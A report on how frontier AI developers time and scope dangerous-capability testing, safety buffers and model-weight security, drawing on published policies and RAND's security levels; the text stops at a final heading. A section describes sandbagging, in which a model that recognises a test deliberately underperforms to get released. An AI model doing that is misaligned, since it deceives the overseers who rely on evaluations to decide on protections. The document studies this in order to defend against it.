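# The timing, scope and cost of early dangerous-capability testing and security at frontier AI developers

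## What developers test for, what they protect, and at which points

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since 2023, all three have published plans to test their models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and to base security and release decisions on the results. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone towards a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) put the scale of such harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and counted only harm that a model directly causes and that would not have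 happened without it.

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can add safeguards, which limit harmful use through filters on requests and answers, access rules and monitoring. It can also tighten security to prevent theft of the model itself.

### From quiz questions to trials with people

Anthropic started with cheap biological tests on Claude 3 in 2024 and then moved to expensive ones. Nick Joseph, then the company's head of training, described them in a May 2024 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Staff began with multiple-choice questions, reasoning that a model that had not improved much on these probably could not help a weapon-maker much. They then ran trials comparing how well people did relevant tasks with Claude and with a search engine.

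The search engine matters because the tests measure added risk. A model that repeats a textbook gives an attacker nothing new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains a fuller sketch of such a trial. Biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some with a search engine alone and some with a search engine plus a GPT model, and the testers compare the two sets for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Undergraduates with some biology coursework do the same exercise. OpenAI had a reason to want both groups: it rated meaningful help to existing experts as "medium" risk, and help that would let anyone with basic training create a known threat as "high". (The document has placeholders where results would go. It was a plan for testing, with no findings in it.)

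Cyber tests are tiered in a similar way. OpenAI's sketch begins with multiple-choice questions drawn from write-ups of penetration tests, the break-ins that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses. At higher tiers, contestants in a hacking competition get help from a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on a vulnerable machine, and security professionals look for flaws in badly configured web servers with and without a model's help.

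Tasks that the model attempts alone fall between the quiz and the human trial. In one of Anthropic's 2023 examples, the model gets a command prompt and the address of a deliberately flawed copy of Anthropic's own service, and passes if it obtains an answer from that service without a valid account. Anthropic classed this as a test of autonomy rather than cyber capability. It was one of five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model would have ten tries at each task, one success would count as a pass, and each try could use about $1,000 of computing. A full round would therefore cost at most about $50,000 in computing, plus pay for the staff who read the transcripts to see why the model had failed.

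Joseph said that automated tests are easy to run once built, while tests that need people can cost much more. The most expensive is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try as hard as they can to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic. Developers therefore tend to run the easier tests first and the expensive ones only if those show warning signs. Failing an easy test is decent evidence that a model cannot do something hard, but passing it shows very little about whether the model is dangerous.

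A model's failure on a quiz is evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard to draw that ability out. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Developers also need a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. Joseph named weak elicitation as one way the whole scheme could fail, since a little more effort might have turned a fail into a pass. Anthropic (2026), the company's running history of the policy, reports a small lapse of this kind in the first year, when some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. By the company's own assessment, the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

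### Why stolen weights defeat every restriction

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, hundreds of billions of them in a large one. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. In a study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would still need the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

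Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions. Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the thief can remove them with further training. Anthropic's 2023 policy assumed that this would almost certainly cost less than 1 per cent of what the original training cost. A developer that publishes its weights deliberately gives up the same controls, and RAND excluded such models from its study because protecting one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

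RAND ranked protection by the attacker it should stop:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional but opportunistic attackers, who spend moderate effort on any one target.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
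- SL5 could plausibly thwart most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

The study listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts it consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 involve but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much less certain than a claim to have reached SL2.

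### The stages of a model's life

Before training starts, there is no model to test, but a developer can make forecasts. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to make internal forecasts before every training run, including an estimate of how likely the new model was to need stronger protections. OpenAI wanted forecasts because measures such as hardened security take time to put in place.

Developers can test partly trained copies of a model during training. They space these tests by effective compute, a rough measure of a model's progress that adjusts training computation for better algorithms. Anthropic set its interval at every fourfold increase. OpenAI's plan covered any increase of more than twofold. Google DeepMind chose sixfold, as Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI's rule would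 produce about four rounds of tests, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one.

Tests run partway through training may underestimate what a model will be able to do, because a half-trained model has not yet had the later training that makes it useful. The tests also have to be ready on time. Joseph recalled that all the planning for Claude 3 depended on evaluations that had to be run mid-training, and that nobody wanted to halt the run just because the tests were late. Developers need to have security in place before training ends, because a partly trained copy is already worth stealing. Anthropic applied its stricter standard to any model that was dangerous at any point in training, including before it had learned to refuse any requests.

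The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff or systems use a model, often before the public can. RAND treated this as a separate environment to secure, alongside training, research, public access over the internet and installation on another organisation's machines. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic planned to log internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for misuse by staff and for unexpected attempts by the model to act in the outside world.

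Earlier tests measure what the model can do with its restraints off, but before release, testers attack the whole product, including its filters and monitoring, to find out what a customer could extract from it. Each new form of access needs its own round of red-teaming. Joseph said this applies when a developer adds image input or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data).

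A released model can gain abilities without any change to its weights, because people find better prompts and connect it to better tools. Anthropic therefore first planned to repeat its tests every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushed rounds meant poorer elicitation. If it discovered that a model already on sale could pass the dangerous-capability evaluations, it would stop offering that model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risk.

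### The if-then frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking test results to protections. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In all three, the developer describes in advance a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it says stronger protections are needed. It tests for signs that a model is getting close, and if they appear, the protections have to be in place before work continues. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), reaching a threshold means both that risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that those safeguards need an upgrade.

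Anthropic organised its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of security and deployment protections matched to a level of capability. It borrowed the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess.

ASL-2, as first written, covered models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but had no real capacity to cause a catastrophe. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level and thought every other frontier model probably belonged there too. ASL-2 required Anthropic to maintain security against opportunistic attackers, publish a description of each significant new model, train models to refuse harmful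 requests, detect misuse, and test regularly for signs of ASL-3.

A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic defined as passing half of the autonomy tasks described above. Before training such a model any further, the company had to make theft unlikely for attackers without state backing and expensive for states. That is roughly RAND's SL3, and Anthropic consulted the RAND study's researchers when drawing up the measures. Before deploying the model, even internally, Anthropic had to show that world-class experts could not get seriously dangerous help from it. If protections were not ready, training or deployment would stop. The tests were meant to trigger somewhat below the danger level to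 leave a safety buffer. Anthropic kept this basic scheme until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

OpenAI graded each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It graded each model both without and with safeguards. The grade without safeguards determined how strong security had to be. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards was "medium" or below. It could continue developing a model that was still "high" with safeguards, but at "critical" it had to stop capability work until safeguards lowered the grade.

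Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and its tests early warning evaluations. If a model set off a warning, the company would apply a mitigation plan covering security and deployment, which would take account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks". This left Google DeepMind more room for judgement than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had written down conditions under which they would stop.

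### Why start now, and how much is enough

Read literally, an if-then policy favors delaying expensive protections until models are dangerous enough to require them. Joseph presented this as one of the policy's advantages. He told 80,000 Hours that if dangerous models arrived in ten years instead of two, Anthropic would not have put its costliest protections in place before it needed them. Someone who thinks models will never be dangerous can accept the same policy, because they would expect the expensive protections never to be required.

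Yet all three companies began this work well before they believed their models were dangerous. When Google DeepMind announced its framework, it called the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models" but still aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025. Anthropic thought Claude 2 was safe in this respect but saw a real chance that the next generation would not be. Joseph described the precautions on harmless models as "building the muscle" for later ones. By September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was describing protections applied before a threshold is reached as part of its standard development process, though this is again the company's own account.

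The rest of this account covers why a developer should test and protect a model that it believes is far from catastrophic, and how much testing and protection it should do. The case for waiting is that early work takes money and attention and may prepare for the wrong danger. The case for starting early is largely about lead time. RAND warned that some of the measures for its highest security level could take years to implement, and a developer that starts only after a test finds a dangerous capability will not have that long.

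Timing and scope are separate choices. Timing is how early the work starts relative to the danger, and scope is which models, risks and stages of a model's life it covers. A developer could start two years ahead but test only its largest model, only for biological weapons and only before release. It would probably miss a cyber capability that emerged during internal use. Another developer that tested every model for every listed risk, but started two weeks before launch, might find that capability too late to build protections against it.

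## How far below a danger threshold the tests must trigger

A test that detects a dangerous ability only once a model has it leaves the developer no time to prepare. Anthropic therefore aims its tests at weaker abilities. Nick Joseph explained this to 80,000 Hours in May 2024 in terms of red lines and yellow lines. Red lines are the dangerous abilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make, as easily as an expert could, a weapon that kills many people. Yellow lines are test results that should appear while a model is still well short of a red line, and the distance between the two is the safety buffer.

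For autonomy, one yellow-line task was to write a worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model that could do this would have some of the skills needed to copy itself across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, but it would still be far from able to do so.

When a model crosses a yellow line, Anthropic has to find out what the result means, and Joseph described three possibilities. If the model is clearly incapable of the real danger, the test was poor and staff take a better one to the board. If the model is close to dangerous, the company turns on its precautions. If the company doesn't know how to make the model safe, it should stop training. All of this takes time, and Joseph said that a gap equivalent to a week of training between the yellow line and the danger threshold "would be really scary". He said Anthropic had set its yellow lines far enough back to leave time to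 adjust, but gave no measurement to support this.

### Working out the size of the buffer

Developers can express the buffer as a multiple of effective compute. With a 6x buffer, effective compute has to grow sixfold from the level at which a model triggers the test to the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

The worst case begins with a model that falls just short of the yellow line. The developer records a pass and keeps training. The next test comes t1 years later and takes t2 years to run, and the developer then needs t3 years to put protections in place. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it will have grown by a factor of g^(t1+t2+t3) by the time the protections work, so the buffer between the yellow line and the danger threshold has to be at least that large.

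It also has to allow for weak elicitation. If testers bring out only part of what a model can do, a model that appears to be at the yellow line is already some way past it. Call that error E. An E of 1 means perfect elicitation, and an E of 2 means that the model performed in the test like one with half its effective compute. The full condition is:

B ≥ E × g^(t1 + t2 + t3)

A developer can shrink the right-hand side by testing more often, testing faster, preparing protections in advance or improving elicitation. It can also stop training when a test triggers, which removes the growth during t3. A small buffer is therefore safe only if the developer will actually stop.

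Effective compute tracks a model's general progress, but skill in biology or hacking may grow faster than the average. The same 6x increase in effective compute could therefore be a wide margin for one danger and a thin one for another. In 2025, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on data related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

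### Anthropic's original figures

To go with its fourfold testing interval, Anthropic aimed in 2023 for a sixfold buffer. Six divided by four leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover testing, response and any elicitation error. If elicitation is perfect and effective compute grows 10x a year, a factor of 1.5 lasts about 2.1 months. At 30x a year it lasts 1.4 months. (Both growth rates are illustrations.)

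Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision in about a month. With a margin of 1.5x, that would leave about five weeks to respond at 10x growth a year and less than two weeks at 30x. An elicitation error of 1.5x would use up the entire margin before testing began. Anthropic could accept such a thin margin in 2023 because it had promised to pause if protections were not ready, so the margin mainly had to cover growth while the tests ran.

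The same calculation applies to other companies' testing intervals. OpenAI's twofold interval would leave a factor of 3 in a 6x buffer, which would last 5.7 months at 10x growth per year. Google DeepMind's sixfold interval would use up the whole buffer, so the company would need a larger one. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might warrant a test at every doubling.

The growth that a calendar interval permits, by contrast, depends on the pace of progress. Six months allows growth of 3.2x at a rate of 10x a year, and 5.5x at 30x a year. The table below shows how much of a 6x buffer remains under each rule, assuming perfect elicitation. It also includes two rates from a worked example in Anthropic's current policy. The first is 9x, for a hypothetical year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The second is 81x, for a year with double that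 progress.

| Growth per year | Time to use up a 6x buffer | Time left after a 4x interval | Time left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 9.8 months | 2.2 months | 3.8 months |
| 10x | 9.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 30x | 6.3 months | 1.4 months | 0.3 months |
| 81x | 4.9 months | 1.1 months | None |

The compute rule works better as progress speeds up, because a faster-growing model reaches its next test sooner. The calendar rule is safer at slow rates but fails completely at the fastest rate. Anthropic also needed the calendar rule because elapsed time was its only measure of gains from better prompting, tools and fine-tuning.

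Under the 2023 policy, if the buffer failed and a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. Its chief executive and head of security would then meet to decide whether the danger was great enough to justify deleting them.

### Setting the line by judgement

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in October 2024, saying it could not confidently estimate the right size. It instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold and to forecast informally how test results might improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

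A trigger set too far below the danger threshold produces false alarms. Anthropic's original autonomy tasks may be an example. A year after making them a trigger for ASL-3, Anthropic concluded that those abilities did not call for that standard, and made them a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation instead. By 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and would begin testing for the actual threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior AI researcher. A false alarm is less disruptive when it triggers preparation than when it triggers every protection at once.

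Google DeepMind never relied on a published multiple in the same way. In its first framework, it promised early warning evaluations that would give "an adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of tests. In the February 2025 version, it gave these evaluations a specific "alert threshold", a result that flags when a model may be reaching a Critical Capability Level. It also planned to test any model that might show an exceptional jump over earlier ones, regardless of the schedule.

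In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for some kinds of risk. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) places these below the company's red lines for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Like Anthropic's checkpoint, each is a named lower level that developers can look for separately. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers a similar approach for automated AI research, in which thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure might trigger milder protections.

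Named lower levels avoid false precision, but they make a developer's margin hard for an outsider to check. Anyone could divide 6x by 4x to get a margin of 1.5x, which isn't possible with a word like "adequate".

### How a set of tests can miss the crossing

The buffer condition assumes that a test triggers when a model crosses the yellow line, but real tests miss some crossings. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when they do.

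They place all dangers on one scale of severity and take the developer's estimate of a model's danger to be the most severe ability that any test has detected. They assume that tests can miss an ability but never raise a false alarm, so the estimate is never too high. Each stretch of the scale has a sensitivity, k, which is high where there are many good tests. The chance that a model advances d units along a stretch without setting off any test there is e^(−k × d). That chance is lower when the tests are better or the model advances further.

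In their simulations, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI becomes one unit more dangerous at each time step. The simulations compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. (The results fit k values of about 2 and 0.5.) When the tests detected the crossing, the more sensitive set was half a step late on average and the weaker set was 1.5 steps late. The weaker set missed the crossing a little under 10 per cent of the time.

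Bova and colleagues then cut sensitivity to 0.1 for everything above level 6, as if the testers had run out of money for harder tests. The weaker set of tests missed the crossing of the danger threshold 40 per cent of the time, and the sensitive set missed it about 10 per cent of the time. When they raised the threshold into this poorly tested range, both sets missed the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time.

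The same formula applies to a safety buffer, with the yellow line as the threshold. If the buffer is one unit wide, a model would cross it unnoticed about 14 per cent of the time with the sensitive tests and 61 per cent with the weaker ones. If it is three units wide, the figures fall to 0.2 per cent and 22 per cent. A wide buffer can therefore make up for mediocre tests, but only if there are tests across its whole width. A developer whose only tests are easy ones clustered at the yellow line gains little from a wider buffer.

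When the simulated testers looked only for severe dangers, at level 6 or above, they detected the threshold crossing about one step later and had almost no earlier sign that danger was rising. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level current models have reached and tests for more severe abilities. They also find that starting late makes testing harder, because the developer has to build more tests in less time, with less evidence about where to aim them.

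In another simulation, developers spend heavily on new tests at first, then cut back as competition increases the rewards for releasing models quickly. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while. AI then becomes too capable for them to measure, and the error jumps just after AI passes the danger threshold. A good record of measuring weak models could therefore give people false confidence in the tests just as AI becomes dangerous.

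People can also explain a warning away. Bova and colleagues describe staff on a tight deadline who dismiss an alarm as a false positive and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. They can easily do this by arguing that the test was a poor one, which is Joseph's first possibility. Anthropic's 2023 policy made this harder by requiring new tests and a board-approved change to the policy before training could resume.

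These simulations use invented numbers, and Bova and colleagues did not estimate the sensitivity of any real set of tests, which they consider difficult to do. Their work helps show where tests need to be, but it cannot establish whether 6x, or any other buffer, is large enough.

### Whether weaker signs come first

Setting tests to trigger below a danger threshold assumes that a model will show weaker abilities before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody has justified this assumption. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

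For a buffer to work, the weaker ability has to exist, and testers have to be able to measure it and find it before the dangerous one arrives. If the gap is smaller than the developer thought, a model could go from apparently safe to dangerous between two tests. More frequent tests would fix that, but no testing schedule would help if the same underlying improvement produced both abilities together. For example, a model that suddenly became much better at keeping track of a long plan might pass the yellow-line tasks and become able to do the dangerous thing in the same week.

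Scaling laws predict a model's overall performance well, but a developer needs to know when a model will acquire one specific ability. Joseph recalled that early work on language models made the benefit of extra computing "very predictable", so researchers could say in advance how good a larger model would be. Sudden jumps should be rare if progress is that smooth, but Joseph named them as a way the scheme could fail. He also described research progress as "pretty bursty", with months in which everything moves quickly and months in which nothing works.

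Even if earlier tests gave no warning of misuse risk, a developer can test the finished model directly and keep it from the public if it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, provided that the testers are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and nobody has stolen the weights. Under those conditions, a missed warning delays the release and forces the developer to build safeguards in a hurry.

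The reply does not work for a model that might cause harm on its own, because training it or using it inside the company could itself be dangerous, and a test afterwards may be too late. The buffer matters most for this kind of risk, for which developers also have the least evidence that warning signs will appear before the danger.

Early tests are still useful because they can catch dangers that develop gradually. But dangers can also appear suddenly, so passing a yellow-line test is weak evidence about the next model. The more a developer doubts that the warning signs will appear in order, the more it should rely on protections that take effect without being triggered by a test.

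### Gains that arrive after the test

A model can also cross a danger threshold without further training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime later gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and the model then exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times.

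If a developer had put its yellow line at 30 per cent on that test and its red line at 60 per cent, the first result would have looked very safe. With better tools, the same weights would then have scored above both lines, and a rule based on training compute would never have triggered a new test.

This is the best reason to begin serious testing early. If a developer first tries hard to elicit an ability when a model is near the danger threshold, any underestimate means the model is already over it. The same underestimate on a much weaker model does no harm, and the developer can learn from it by later retesting that model with new tools and seeing how far the score moves. This gives the developer some idea of E before it has to depend on the answer.

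Developers can also try to include future gains in the test itself. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost would make it dangerous. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic was to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning, expert prompts and extra software. Staff also had to leave room for improvements in the months after the test, in case someone stole the model and kept working on it, although the company said such effects were very hard to estimate. Joseph advised giving the task to the researchers most skilled at getting results out of models, who are also the people a company most wants working on its next product.

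Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do but never an upper one. If testers can't get a model to do something, even with great effort, that shows only that those testers failed with the tools they had. The buffer below the danger threshold has to cover any ability the tests missed, and no one has a principled way to measure how large that is.

The problem also affects how often to test. When Anthropic moved from three-month to six-month rounds, it accepted a longer gap between tests (t1) in the hope of a smaller elicitation error (E). The extra three months allow 1.8x more growth at a rate of 10x a year, and 2.3x more at 30x a year. The change was therefore worthwhile only if more careful testing reduced the elicitation error by at least the same factor. That seems plausible given results like Project Naptime's, but Anthropic has published no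 figures that would settle it.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a model is trying to do well, but a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, for example because a poor score makes it more likely to be released. Researchers call this sandbagging. It is worse than ordinary weak elicitation because the error may grow with the model's ability, as a stronger model might be able to hide more. Bova and colleagues warn that poorly designed tests could then make AI appear to be getting safer as it became more dangerous.

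Joseph hoped to solve this by testing early. Developers may then find models that try to deceive them and fail, and can stop before training one that succeeds. He told 80,000 Hours that this was not certain to work. It would fail if the first model able to sandbag were also good at it, which is the sudden-jump problem again.

Another idea is to train the model to show its full ability, which works well against ordinary refusals. Joseph was less sure it would work against a model trying to trick its testers. Barnett and Thiergart think it could succeed where people have examples to train on, such as known software flaws. It would not bring out a skill that no human has, because nobody could write the examples. Joseph also mentioned reading the notes a model writes to itself as it works, and examining its internal workings for signs of deception, but in 2024 he thought both methods needed to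 become much more robust.

By October 2026, the question of whether a model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms had become part of Google's formal safety reporting. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in its assessment of weapons risks, next to the results for critical and tracked capability levels.

### Whether intervals of months are still short enough

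Anthropic's current policy replaces the old 4x rule with a publishing schedule. Anthropic must release a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company can test more often than it publishes, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy how much a model may grow between tests.

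Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar schedule for the industry. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, developers would share models for outside review up to 30 days before release, and the reviewers would update their tests every quarter. If effective compute grows 10x a year, it grows about 1.2x in 30 days and about 1.8x in a quarter.

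Whether such intervals are short enough depends mostly on how long the developer takes to respond. Suppose a developer has a 6x buffer, tests every six months, needs one month to run the tests and three more to finish its protections, and keeps training throughout. Even with perfect elicitation, the buffer is large enough only if effective compute grows by less than about 8.6x a year. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, 9x, is slightly too fast. Testing every three months raises the limit to about 22x.

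If the protections need only a few more weeks, testing every six months is workable at 10x growth, because it leaves 2.3 months after a month of testing. An elicitation error of 1.5x would reduce that to about a week. At 30x growth, the buffer would run out before the month of testing was over.

Progress may also speed up when the tests matter most. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a possible sign that AI has begun to automate its own development. In its example, growth would rise from 9x a year to 81x. A 6x buffer would then last less than five months, so a developer that tests every six months could pass one test and have a dangerous model before the next.

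Six months therefore makes sense only as the maximum time between tests. A developer should test sooner when a model has grown by a set amount, when progress speeds up, or when someone finds a much better way of using a model it has already tested. It should also have most of its protections ready before a test triggers, because at these growth rates a safety buffer leaves weeks or a few months to finish them.

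## When work on security and safeguards has to begin

A safety buffer provides weeks or months, which may be enough time to add a filter but is far too little to build a data centre that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. A developer that may need such a data centre therefore has to start work on it before any test has triggered.

The lead time of a protection is the time between starting work on it and having it in place and working. The rule for timing is to start no later than the earliest date at which the developer may plausibly need the protection, minus the lead time. If N is that date and L is the lead time, the latest safe start is:

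S = N − L

A developer that might need a protection in January 2028 can wait until October 2027 to start work on it if setup takes three months, but should have started in January 2025 if setup takes three years.

Both N and L are guesses. A developer that used its middle estimate of each would be late about half the time, so the rule uses an early date for N, and L should be a pessimistic estimate. The threshold for "plausibly" also matters, because a developer that acts on a 5 per cent chance may start years before one that waits for even odds.

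The lead time for a safeguard runs until it works in practice, which can be long after it is invented. Holden Karnofsky helped devise the first safety frameworks in 2023 and has worked on Anthropic's full-time since January 2025. Speaking for himself, he has described what it took to make Claude resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) on weapons topics. Researchers had to develop filters. Other staff then had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, handle complaints about harmless requests that were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Much of this depended on people in other departments who were busy with their own priorities.

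### Weeks, months and years

Work on software that a company already controls can go quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of goals and progress, describes a tool that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. Anthropic had begun the project by early April 2026 and had a working prototype by the end of September.

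Lead times can also shrink. Anthropic used to rely on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, to test its biological-weapons filters against attack. It has since built an automated system that does the same job. On eight questions and three generations of filters, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. This is the company's own comparison and covers one kind of filter, but a developer that can test a filter against attack in two days can safely start work on it later.

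A full set of protections takes longer. Anthropic published its ASL-3 standard in September 2023 and turned the protections on in May 2025, 20 months later. The true lead time may have been shorter, since the company did not necessarily begin all the work right away.

Buildings and chips have the longest lead times. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, securing electricity and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. Developers are now choosing sites and layouts for data centres they will use in 2028. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security features at the outset is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. A developer that leaves them out may have to wait until its next building to add them.

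### What each security level requires

The RAND scale shows where the lead time starts to grow. SL2 is mostly standard industry practice applied without gaps, including encrypted disks, secure email, outside reviews and a short list of monitored systems that hold all copies of the weights. The higher levels include everything below them and add measures such as these:

| Level | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
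|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Dedicated devices for weights; access only through software that makes copying harder; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them; vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; formal verification (mathematical proof) of key hardware; very few permitted suppliers | 8 |

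At SL3, a company mostly has to buy, configure and enforce things that already exist. At SL4, RAND's recommendations no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so the company may have to change how it sets up its data centres. It also has to give up more productivity and convenience.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 because a company could not buy the necessary parts. It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 calls for keeping a model's weights off any outside network, but a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND suggested developing a device, similar to the hardware modules that guard cryptographic keys, that would let a model work without giving anyone a copy of it. It also expected companies to need help from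 national security agencies.

Part of that judgement has since changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for inference, which means running models that are already trained. The design uses one-way data links, fixed software and tight limits on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. The design doesn't cover training, and even an inference facility still has to be designed in full and constructed.

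### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the requirements that take years to meet. The standard is meant to defend against attackers equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

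Facilities are one such requirement. Any system with network access to protected models would have to be housed in a room built to the US government's specifications for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, there are no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through two interlocking doors. The room also needs shielding, because computers emit radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. Inside, the racks that run protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

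Chips have a firmer deadline. Under the standard, an AI chip should be able to stop the computer it is plugged into from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design for manufacture, so a developer that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for memory isolation and that commercial security plans generally leave out physical attacks.

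Staffing takes time because the people with the closest access to the weights need the deepest checks. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The company would recheck everyone at that level every 13 months. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, and her colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a major state, but Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the industry. In her May 2025 talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she also pointed to the many foreign staff whom developers could not replace. A company would therefore need to design a new vetting system before it could start vetting people.

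The network requirements may force a company to change how it trains models. The standard keeps the systems that handle protected weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks. This might be unworkable for a company that trains one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative. A company would want to find out whether that works long before relying on it.

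### How long SL5 might take

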